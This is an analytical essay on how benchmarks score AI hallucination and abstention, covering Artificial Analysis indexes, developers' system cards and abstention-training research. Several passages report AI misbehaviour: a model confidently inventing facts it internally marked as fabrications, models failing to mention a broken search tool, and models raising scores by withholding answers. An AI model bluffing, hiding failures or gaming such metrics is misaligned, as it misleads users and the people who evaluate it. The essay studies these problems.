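At launch, Artificial Analysis described AA-Omniscience as a complement to its Intelligence Index. Two months later it added the benchmark to version 4.0 of the index and dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which top models had largely mastered. According to VentureBeat, accuracy and hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience each counted for 6.25% of the new index.

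Halving a model's hallucination rate H adds w × H/2 to the index, where w is the weight of non-hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate). At the current weight of 5%, the gain is 0.025 points for each percentage point of H. The table shows how the weights have changed and what a model with a hallucination rate of 50% would gain by halving it without losing any right answers.

| Index version | Accuracy | Non-hallucination | Gain from halving a 50% rate |
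|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | 6.25% | 6.25% | 1.6 points |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | 8% | 4% | 1.0 point |
| 4.2 and 4.3 (September 2026) | 10% | 5% | 1.25 points |
| 5.0 (October 2026) | 10% | 5% | 1.25 points |

A gain of 1.25 points can matter at the top of the table. When version 5.0 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Opus 5.5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, so halving that rate would have more than doubled its one-point lead. Halving Gemini 4 Argon's rate, which was already 4%, would have added only a tenth of a point.

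The biggest change came in June 2026, when version 4.1 reduced non-hallucination from the same weight as accuracy to half as much. Artificial Analysis described the version as a shift towards agentic tasks, in which models use tools to complete longer pieces of work, but gave no reason in its announcement for the new split between accuracy and non-hallucination. The shift towards agentic tasks doesn't explain it, because AA-Omniscience's total weight barely changed, from 12.5% to 12%.

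In September, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of AA-Omniscience in its index to 15%. Its stated reason was that the test's questions were private, and it did not cite the test's penalty for errors. It wanted private questions to make up 40% of the index, twice the previous share, so that developers would find it harder to tune their models to the test. Version 5.0 raised the private share to 60% and left AA-Omniscience at 15%.

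Even so, there was a good case for moving away from equal weights. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and 30% incorrectly and abstains on the rest, for a hallucination rate of 50%. It then starts withholding 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones per hundred questions. Its accuracy falls to 25% and its hallucination rate to 20%. Under version 4.0's equal weights, the index would have risen by 0.9 points, although the model showed no ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Under the current weights, the index would not change.

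The index also implies a confidence threshold, as any rule for errors and abstentions does. Let A be the model's accuracy, H its hallucination rate, both as fractions, and r the weight of accuracy divided by the weight of non-hallucination. Giving one more answer, with probability p of being right, raises the index if

p > 1 / (r(1 − A) + 1 − H)

For the example model before it became cautious, raising r from 1 to 2 lowered the threshold from 91% to 59%, and the corresponding error penalty from 10 to about 1.4. The new penalty is close to the penalty of 1 in the benchmark's own net score, and seems more reasonable for general use. But the threshold still rises with a model's accuracy, because the index uses the hallucination rate. It is about 83% for Claude Opus 5.5 and above 100% for Claude Fable 5.2, so an extra right answer would lower Fable 5.2's index score. Using the net score would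 avoid this, since its threshold is 50% for every model.

None of the other eight tests in version 5.0 has a separate score for abstention, and the index has no separate score for consistency. When Artificial Analysis runs a task several times for the index, it generally averages the results. It does use pass^5 for AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis benchmark outside the index.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions. Non-hallucination has a weight of 10% in law and in medicine, 5% in finance, and zero in engineering, economics, and strategy and operations. Artificial Analysis says it bases the weights on how often real tasks in each field require an ability. It mentions invented cases and statutes for law, and invented doses and drug interactions for medicine.

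Varying the weights by profession is a practical answer to the objection that no single penalty fits every use, but the zero weight for engineering is hard to justify. Kalai and colleagues' example of a dangerous hallucination was an engineering error, a false figure for the load a lift can carry. Frequency is a poor guide here because a rare error can still do serious harm.

### The Decision Index

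In November 2026, Artificial Analysis adopted a stricter approach on a smaller leaderboard, the Decision Index, which ranks "decision models". These models choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each option. A company might use one to send a customer's complaint to the right team. The leaderboard also includes a few ordinary language models for comparison.

The first version of the index used headline metrics that ignored confidence. Artificial Analysis said it wanted version 2 to reflect real-world usefulness better and to guard against gaming. It introduced a Decision Score, which now applies to 85% of the index. If p is the probability a model gives its chosen answer, and c is 1 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

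Decision Score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

A model that gives its answer a 90% probability scores 99.5 if the answer is right and 9.5 if it is wrong. At 50%, it scores 87.5 if right and 37.5 if wrong. Probability placed on "I don't know" reduces the probability left for an answer, so a model that places all of it there scores about 50.

This is accuracy minus the Brier score, moved to a scale from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis describes it as the average payoff over every possible confidence threshold, which follows from the penalty rule. For a threshold t, let a right answer earn 1 − t, a wrong one lose t, and an abstention earn 0. These are the usual points for an error penalty of t/(1 − t), multiplied by 1 − t. The model answers only at thresholds below p, so its average payoff is

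∫₀ᵖ (c − t) dt = cp − p²/2

Doubling this, adding 1 and multiplying by 50 gives the Decision Score. The tester therefore doesn't have to pick a penalty or run the test several times. The drawback is that all thresholds count equally. A hospital that acts on an answer only at 95% confidence may care little about how a model does at 20%, and would need the separate scores that Ravikumar proposed.

Version 2 also added an option to decline to HLE-MultiChoice, a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A test of factual knowledge adapted from AA-Omniscience already had such an option. Both tests now vary the option's wording among ten phrases, presumably so that a model can't score well by learning to pick one familiar sentence. Artificial Analysis also cut both tests' weights from 25% to 15% in this version. It gave no specific reason, though it needed room for three new tests.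 One of them, AA-Symmetry, checks whether a model gives the same answer when the options are reordered or the question is reworded.

An early result shows that a model can raise its score by declining more questions. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) reports that Subquadratic's new model took first place in December, one point ahead of two rivals. Its score on HLE-MultiChoice was better than the previous version's because it attempted 22% of the questions instead of 50%, even though its accuracy fell from 9% to 2%.

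By subtraction, its wrong answers fell from about 41 to 20 per hundred questions, a real improvement for anyone who would act on the answers. But the model chose poorly which answers to withhold. If the two versions would otherwise have given the same answers, Snap 1.3 withheld seven right and 21 wrong answers per hundred questions, so a quarter of the withheld answers were right, compared with only about one in eleven of those it still gave.

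## What developers report, and whether scoring changes their models

A leaderboard that deducts points for errors helps buyers choose among existing models. Kalai and colleagues also expect developers to build different models once the scores change. AA-Omniscience began deducting points in November 2025, so about a year of results can now be compared with that expectation. The information developers publish about their own models is also evidence, because any developer could choose to report abstentions.

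Developers put most of these figures in system cards, the long documents on testing and risk that accompany new models. Launch posts are shorter and are written for a wider audience.

### OpenAI's changing tests

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks responses to a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI has published this ranking since May 2024, more than a year before its researchers' preprint on hallucination. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), training includes a large, varied set of examples that teach the model to apply the Model Spec.

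The company's published tests have followed the ranking less closely over time. Its 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini gave both accuracy and a hallucination rate on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, so a reader could roughly work out how often each model abstained. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* gives o3's hallucination rate as 33%, twice that of the older o1, although o3 was the most accurate of the three models compared. Because o3 made more claims, it gave more correct answers and more false ones. OpenAI wrote that "more research is needed" to explain the result.

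GPT-5 followed in August 2025. In its system card, OpenAI claimed "significant advances in reducing hallucinations", but on SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking was only marginally better than o3, and the faster gpt-5-main hallucinated slightly more than o3. The improvement was much clearer on real ChatGPT conversations with browsing turned on. In the table, the first three columns of figures come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the last is calculated from them.

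| Model | Share of claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made 0.5 fewer correct claims per response and about 0.8 fewer wrong ones. Most users would accept that trade. The change from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main is harder to judge. The newer model made 0.9 fewer correct claims per response and about 0.4 fewer wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong claim does more than twice as much harm as a correct one does good. However, some of the missing correct claims may have been padding, which users would lose nothing without.

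The evaluation in the GPT-5.2 card used similar conversations. Aigazine reports that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its responses had a major error. The figures were 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released two months after the preprint, was worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

The figures for GPT-5 Thinking also differ from those in its own card. Its share of wrong claims is a quarter of the earlier figure, while its share of responses with a major error is 50% higher. OpenAI must have changed the test, the grading or the model. Readers can therefore compare models within one card, but they can't combine figures from successive cards into a trend.

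OpenAI changed the test again for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It took ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, and measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the lowest reasoning settings. If some of the flagged conversations came from Sol, the comparison was biased against Sol, because those conversations were chosen for containing its errors.

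Neither measure counts abstentions or correct claims, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would get a perfect result on both. Shorter answers also have fewer chances to contain an error, but the hallucination section describes no adjustment for length. OpenAI does adjust for length on the card's health tests, where longer answers have more chances to earn credit. On the test for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points per 500 characters.

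One of the card's tests of deception comes closer to measuring abstention. OpenAI gave the models a broken search tool and tasks that would normally require a web search, then counted how often the final message failed to mention the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. This is good evidence that Astra is better at reporting that it couldn't look something up, but the test doesn't show how often Astra reports that it can't recall something.

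### Anthropic's net score

Anthropic's cards are closer to what critics of accuracy as a metric want. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's key measure was the net score on three sets of questions, answered without web search: SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience, and an internal set of difficult questions written by people.

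The cards for Claude Opus 5 in July and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September measured factual recall only on the public questions from AA-Omniscience. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.) Both cards report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as well as the net score, much as Ravikumar proposed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview had separate sections on hallucination in languages other than English and on questions with false premises, but the July and September cards do not. A model's abstentions in these two areas may differ from its abstentions on ordinary English questions.

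The results don't show a steady fall in errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports a net score of 49 on a scale from −100 to 100. The model's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its rate of wrong answers was also 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points, Opus 5 attempted about 17 more questions in every hundred and got 65% of the extra ones right. This raised its net score, because answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Opus 4.8 would still be better for a user who considers an error more than about 1.8 times as bad as a right answer is good.

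Mythos 5.1 moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives it a net score of 57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. The model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Because the error penalty is 1 and the net score hardly changed, about half of the extra answers must have been right. A developer watching only the net score would see no reason to prevent such answers. Anthropic deserves credit for describing the change in the card's opening summary, where readers who skip the detailed results will still see it.

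The accuracy figures are also in some doubt, because the models could have learned some of the answers from the test. The questions in the public set had been online since AA-Omniscience launched, and the two models' training data run to May and June 2026.

The Opus 5 card describes how Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, mostly on transcripts from an early version of Opus 5 that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some of them, the model invented facts while internally representing them as fabrications. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. The transcripts were a selected sample, so they can't show how common this is. But the model apparently had some internal sign that it was bluffing, which is necessary for a penalty to deter bluffing.

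Factual recall was the weak point of Opus 5, which was otherwise careful. It almost always read the documentation before running an unfamiliar command, and it flagged every planted flaw in a set of data analyses. It also got a perfect score on a test where the evidence was confusing and the right decision was always to leave a computer system alone. A model could do well on that test by hesitating for any reason. Anthropic notes that the older Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5 on it because Opus 4.7 was more hesitant to act, not because it investigated more thoroughly.

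The November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 describes a different calibration problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the card's account of an exercise in which participants worked with the model on two research scenarios. Anthropic judged the model highly capable of reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", since it tended to overestimate how new a minor variation on existing work was. Short-answer questions would not detect this problem. The model has the best net score on AA-Omniscience, but a researcher who relied on it to assess whether an idea was original could still lose months.

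### What reaches the launch post

Anthropic did not lead with that net score when it released the model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with coding, reasoning and vision, along with feats such as formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Its headings cover performance, coding, cybersecurity, science, safety, privacy and availability, and none mentions factual accuracy or abstention.

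When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it quoted a SimpleQA score as evidence of progress on factual accuracy. Only the model's results on AA-Omniscience showed how readily it guessed when it didn't know an answer.

Kalai and colleagues assume that developers compete on the numbers they advertise, so launch posts matter for their argument. On this evidence, the net score has influenced how one large developer tests its models, but developers have not started advertising it. A company may still work hard on a measure it does not advertise, since it has to satisfy customers as well as attract them.

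### How results have moved

The table compares earlier and later models from three developers on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on version 1.1, which has fewer easy questions, so small differences between scores from different versions of the benchmark mean little.

| Developer | Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
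| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 40% | 88% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1.1 | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Google's models changed most. The hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points to 50% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, and then to 4% with Gemini 4 Argon. The switch to version 1.1 can't explain a fall from 40 wrong answers per hundred to two, because it lowered net scores by only 2 points on average. Argon also answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro had. Harder questions explain some of that decline, but it would also be expected if Google had trained the model to withhold answers that would sometimes have been right.

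The trend for OpenAI depends on the measure. GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record in April 2026, within days of the *Nature* paper, but its hallucination rate was 86%, higher than GPT-5's. It still gave 12 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than GPT-5, and its net score was about 20, compared with −10 for GPT-5. Wrong answers fell because GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, but on nearly all the remaining questions it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

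Anthropic's models show a similar pattern from a lower starting point. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% on version 1, down from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Fable 5 then came first on net score and accuracy but fifteenth on hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5.2 later had a rate of about 57% on version 1.1. Wrong answers nevertheless fell from 31 per hundred questions for Claude 4.1 Opus to 12 for Fable 5.2.

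All three developers therefore reduced the number of wrong answers, but only Google did so mainly by making its models abstain. For the other two, most of the improvement came from models giving more correct answers, which accuracy scoring already rewarded.

### Whether the scores caused the changes

Google's Gemini models provide the best evidence that scoring changes how developers build models. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out three months after AA-Omniscience showed how much its predecessor guessed, and a month after the Intelligence Index began to include the hallucination rate. At the index's weights in early 2026, a 38-point fall in that rate would have added about 2.4 points to a model's index score if accuracy stayed the same. The best models are often only a point or two apart. Developers can also use post-training to change how often a model abstains, which takes much less time than building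 a new model.

But Google had other reasons to act. An 88% hallucination rate was embarrassing whether or not it counted towards an index, and customers in law or medicine would have complained about invented facts even if there had been no leaderboard. Google may also have begun the work before the benchmark appeared. The dates fit all of these explanations.

Models' hallucination rates already differed widely before AA-Omniscience could have influenced them. In the benchmark's first results, the rates were 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus, 64% for xAI's Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5, and all three models had been released before the benchmark launched. Developers' own training choices must have produced that 33-point spread, so a later difference of similar size isn't necessarily a response to the score.

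OpenAI's clearest improvement also came too early to be a response to changes in public scoring. The GPT-5 card, which reported a large reduction in wrong claims, appeared a month before the preprint and three months before AA-Omniscience. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of SimpleQA when the main benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The preprint's ideas could have circulated inside OpenAI before publication, but that would be an effect of the research, not of the public scores, which had not changed.

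OpenAI's stated aims fit this account. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports that the company wants a model to use an outside tool, ask for help or stop responding when it is unsure, instead of guessing. Those aims don't depend on any leaderboard, but they don't guarantee results either. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Matching that 36% without losing any right answers would have raised its Intelligence Index score by about three points. GPT-5.5 topped benchmarks without that gain, and OpenAI either didn't respond to the incentive or couldn't do so in time.

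Hallucination results for Anthropic's models moved in different directions, although the models all faced the same public scores. Anthropic describes hallucination in Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but Opus 5 gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5.1 gave more than Mythos 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 was more prone to hallucination than Fable 5, which came out earlier. The same outside pressure would not produce such mixed results unless something else mattered more for each model.

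With three metrics to choose from, almost any model will look as if its developer optimised one of them. GPT-5.5 looks built for accuracy, Fable 5.2 for net score, and Argon for a low hallucination rate. Argon was right on about 96% of the questions it attempted and left half unanswered, so it was probably withholding many answers that were more likely to be right than wrong, which lowers its net score. These matches would be convincing only if the developers had announced their targets beforehand.

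So far, scoring has most directly influenced what developers measure. Anthropic now runs an outside company's test on its own models before release, uses a score that deducts points for errors, and reports the result even when it is unflattering. Developers can hardly manage a trade-off they don't measure, but this effect is still smaller than the one Kalai and colleagues predict.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

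Public scores influence models indirectly, through developers' decisions. A developer can also use the same scoring rule directly in training. Reinforcement learning makes responses that earn a high reward more likely, so a model rewarded only for right answers learns to guess.

TruthRL, a method from 2025, uses three rewards in place of two. A right answer gets the highest reward, an abstention a lower one and a wrong answer the lowest, with another language model classifying the responses. The rewards are the same for every question, so the model learns a single level of caution. RLCR, also from 2025, makes the model state its confidence and rewards it for accuracy minus the Brier score, the same combination that underlies the Decision Score. Its developers reported much better calibration without a loss of accuracy, which is possible because RLCR doesn't require the model to withhold answers.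 A method that teaches abstention will usually lose some right answers, since no model can perfectly identify which of its answers are wrong.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training a model to abstain with training a separate component to check an unmodified model's answers. They gave Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, short factual questions and a confidence threshold t. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention earned 0, as in the derivation of the Decision Score. At a threshold of 85%, for example, a right answer earned 0.15 and a wrong one lost 0.85.

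They trained the model in four ways, three times each. Two of the methods paired each question with only one threshold, and the other two paired it with all three training thresholds (60%, 75% and 90%). One of the methods that used all three was a control. Its prompts stated different thresholds, but its reward always used 75%. Comparing against this control tested whether the model learned anything from rewards that matched the stated threshold. They then tested the model at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which were not used in training.

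None of the differences between the training methods produced a consistent gain. This is disappointing for open rubrics, which need models that respond to the stakes given in the question. However, the experiment was tiny by a large developer's standards, with 504 questions and about 12,000 responses per run on one machine, and the model had no preliminary training in how to abstain. Terven and colleagues note that earlier researchers who varied the reward for abstaining ran into limits on exploration. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, so a model that almost never says "I don't know" has few chances to learn that abstaining is rewarded.

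The separate checker worked better than a filter that needed less computation. The original model answered 2,000 training questions four times each, and the checker learned from those 8,000 examples to predict which answers were right. It showed an answer only if the estimated probability of its being right was above the threshold. The filter asked the original model whether its own answer was true, then adjusted the resulting probability using a further 500 questions.

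On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the simple filter let through answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The learned checker let through answers to 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. For every hundred questions, the learned checker gave the user about 26 right answers instead of 16, with between four and five wrong answers in both cases. The model's knowledge was the same throughout, so the gain came entirely from better choices about which answers to show. The grading counted some valid answers as wrong if they didn't match the reference wording, but the finding held when people reviewed a sample.

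The improvement only partly carried over to a second set of questions, NQ-Open. The checker still beat the filter there, but its average reward was below zero, so a system that never answered would have done better. Terven and colleagues had adjusted the checker's probabilities on TriviaQA and did not readjust them for NQ-Open. If a developer tuned a model's caution on one public benchmark, the model could likewise get an excellent score there but show poor judgement elsewhere.

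These experiments show that rewards can change how well a system abstains, at least on questions like those it trained on. They provide little evidence about whether leaderboards change models, because a developer that wants a more cautious model can use such a reward regardless of public scores, and other developers can ignore those scores.

### How to isolate the effect of a public score

One way to look for an effect is to check whether models change after a scoring rule does. In June 2026, the Intelligence Index went from weighting the hallucination rate equally with accuracy to weighting it half as much, which reduced the penalty for guessing. If developers followed the index closely, later models should have answered more readily. Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September did, but Gemini 4 Argon in October answered much less readily. Opus 5 is also doubtful evidence of an effect, because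 it must have been nearly finished when the weights changed. A useful comparison would need many more models and the dates on which developers fixed their training plans.

Tests that developers had no reason to prepare for would show how far an improvement extends. AA-Omniscience's prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident, whereas SimpleQA's standard prompt does not. If Argon abstained just as carefully without the instruction, and on questions with false premises or in other languages, Google would have changed the model's general behaviour. If Argon went back to guessing, the improvement would be tied to one kind of prompt. Scores on AA-Omniscience's public and private questions match closely, which rules out simple memorisation as the main explanation for high scores. But both sets use the same format, so the match doesn't show whether the improvement extends to other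 kinds of prompt.

A leaderboard could also test by experiment whether scoring changes models. AA-Omniscience already divides its questions into fields such as law, health and business. Its organisers could choose half the fields at random and announce a year ahead that only those would carry a heavier penalty for errors. If models later became more cautious in the chosen fields than in the others, the announcement would be the likely cause. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, since a developer might respond by making its models more cautious about everything.

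Developers hold the most informative records, because they choose among many candidate versions of a model before each release and know which scores they looked at and which versions they rejected. A developer could take one pretrained model, have similar teams post-train it, and let some teams select versions by accuracy and others by a score that penalizes errors. It could compare the finished models on real conversations that neither group had seen. Short of that, it could publish the cases in which a worse hallucination score delayed a release or made it keep a technique that lowered accuracy. OpenAI has said that concerns about hallucination can now block a launch, but it has not published an example of this happening.
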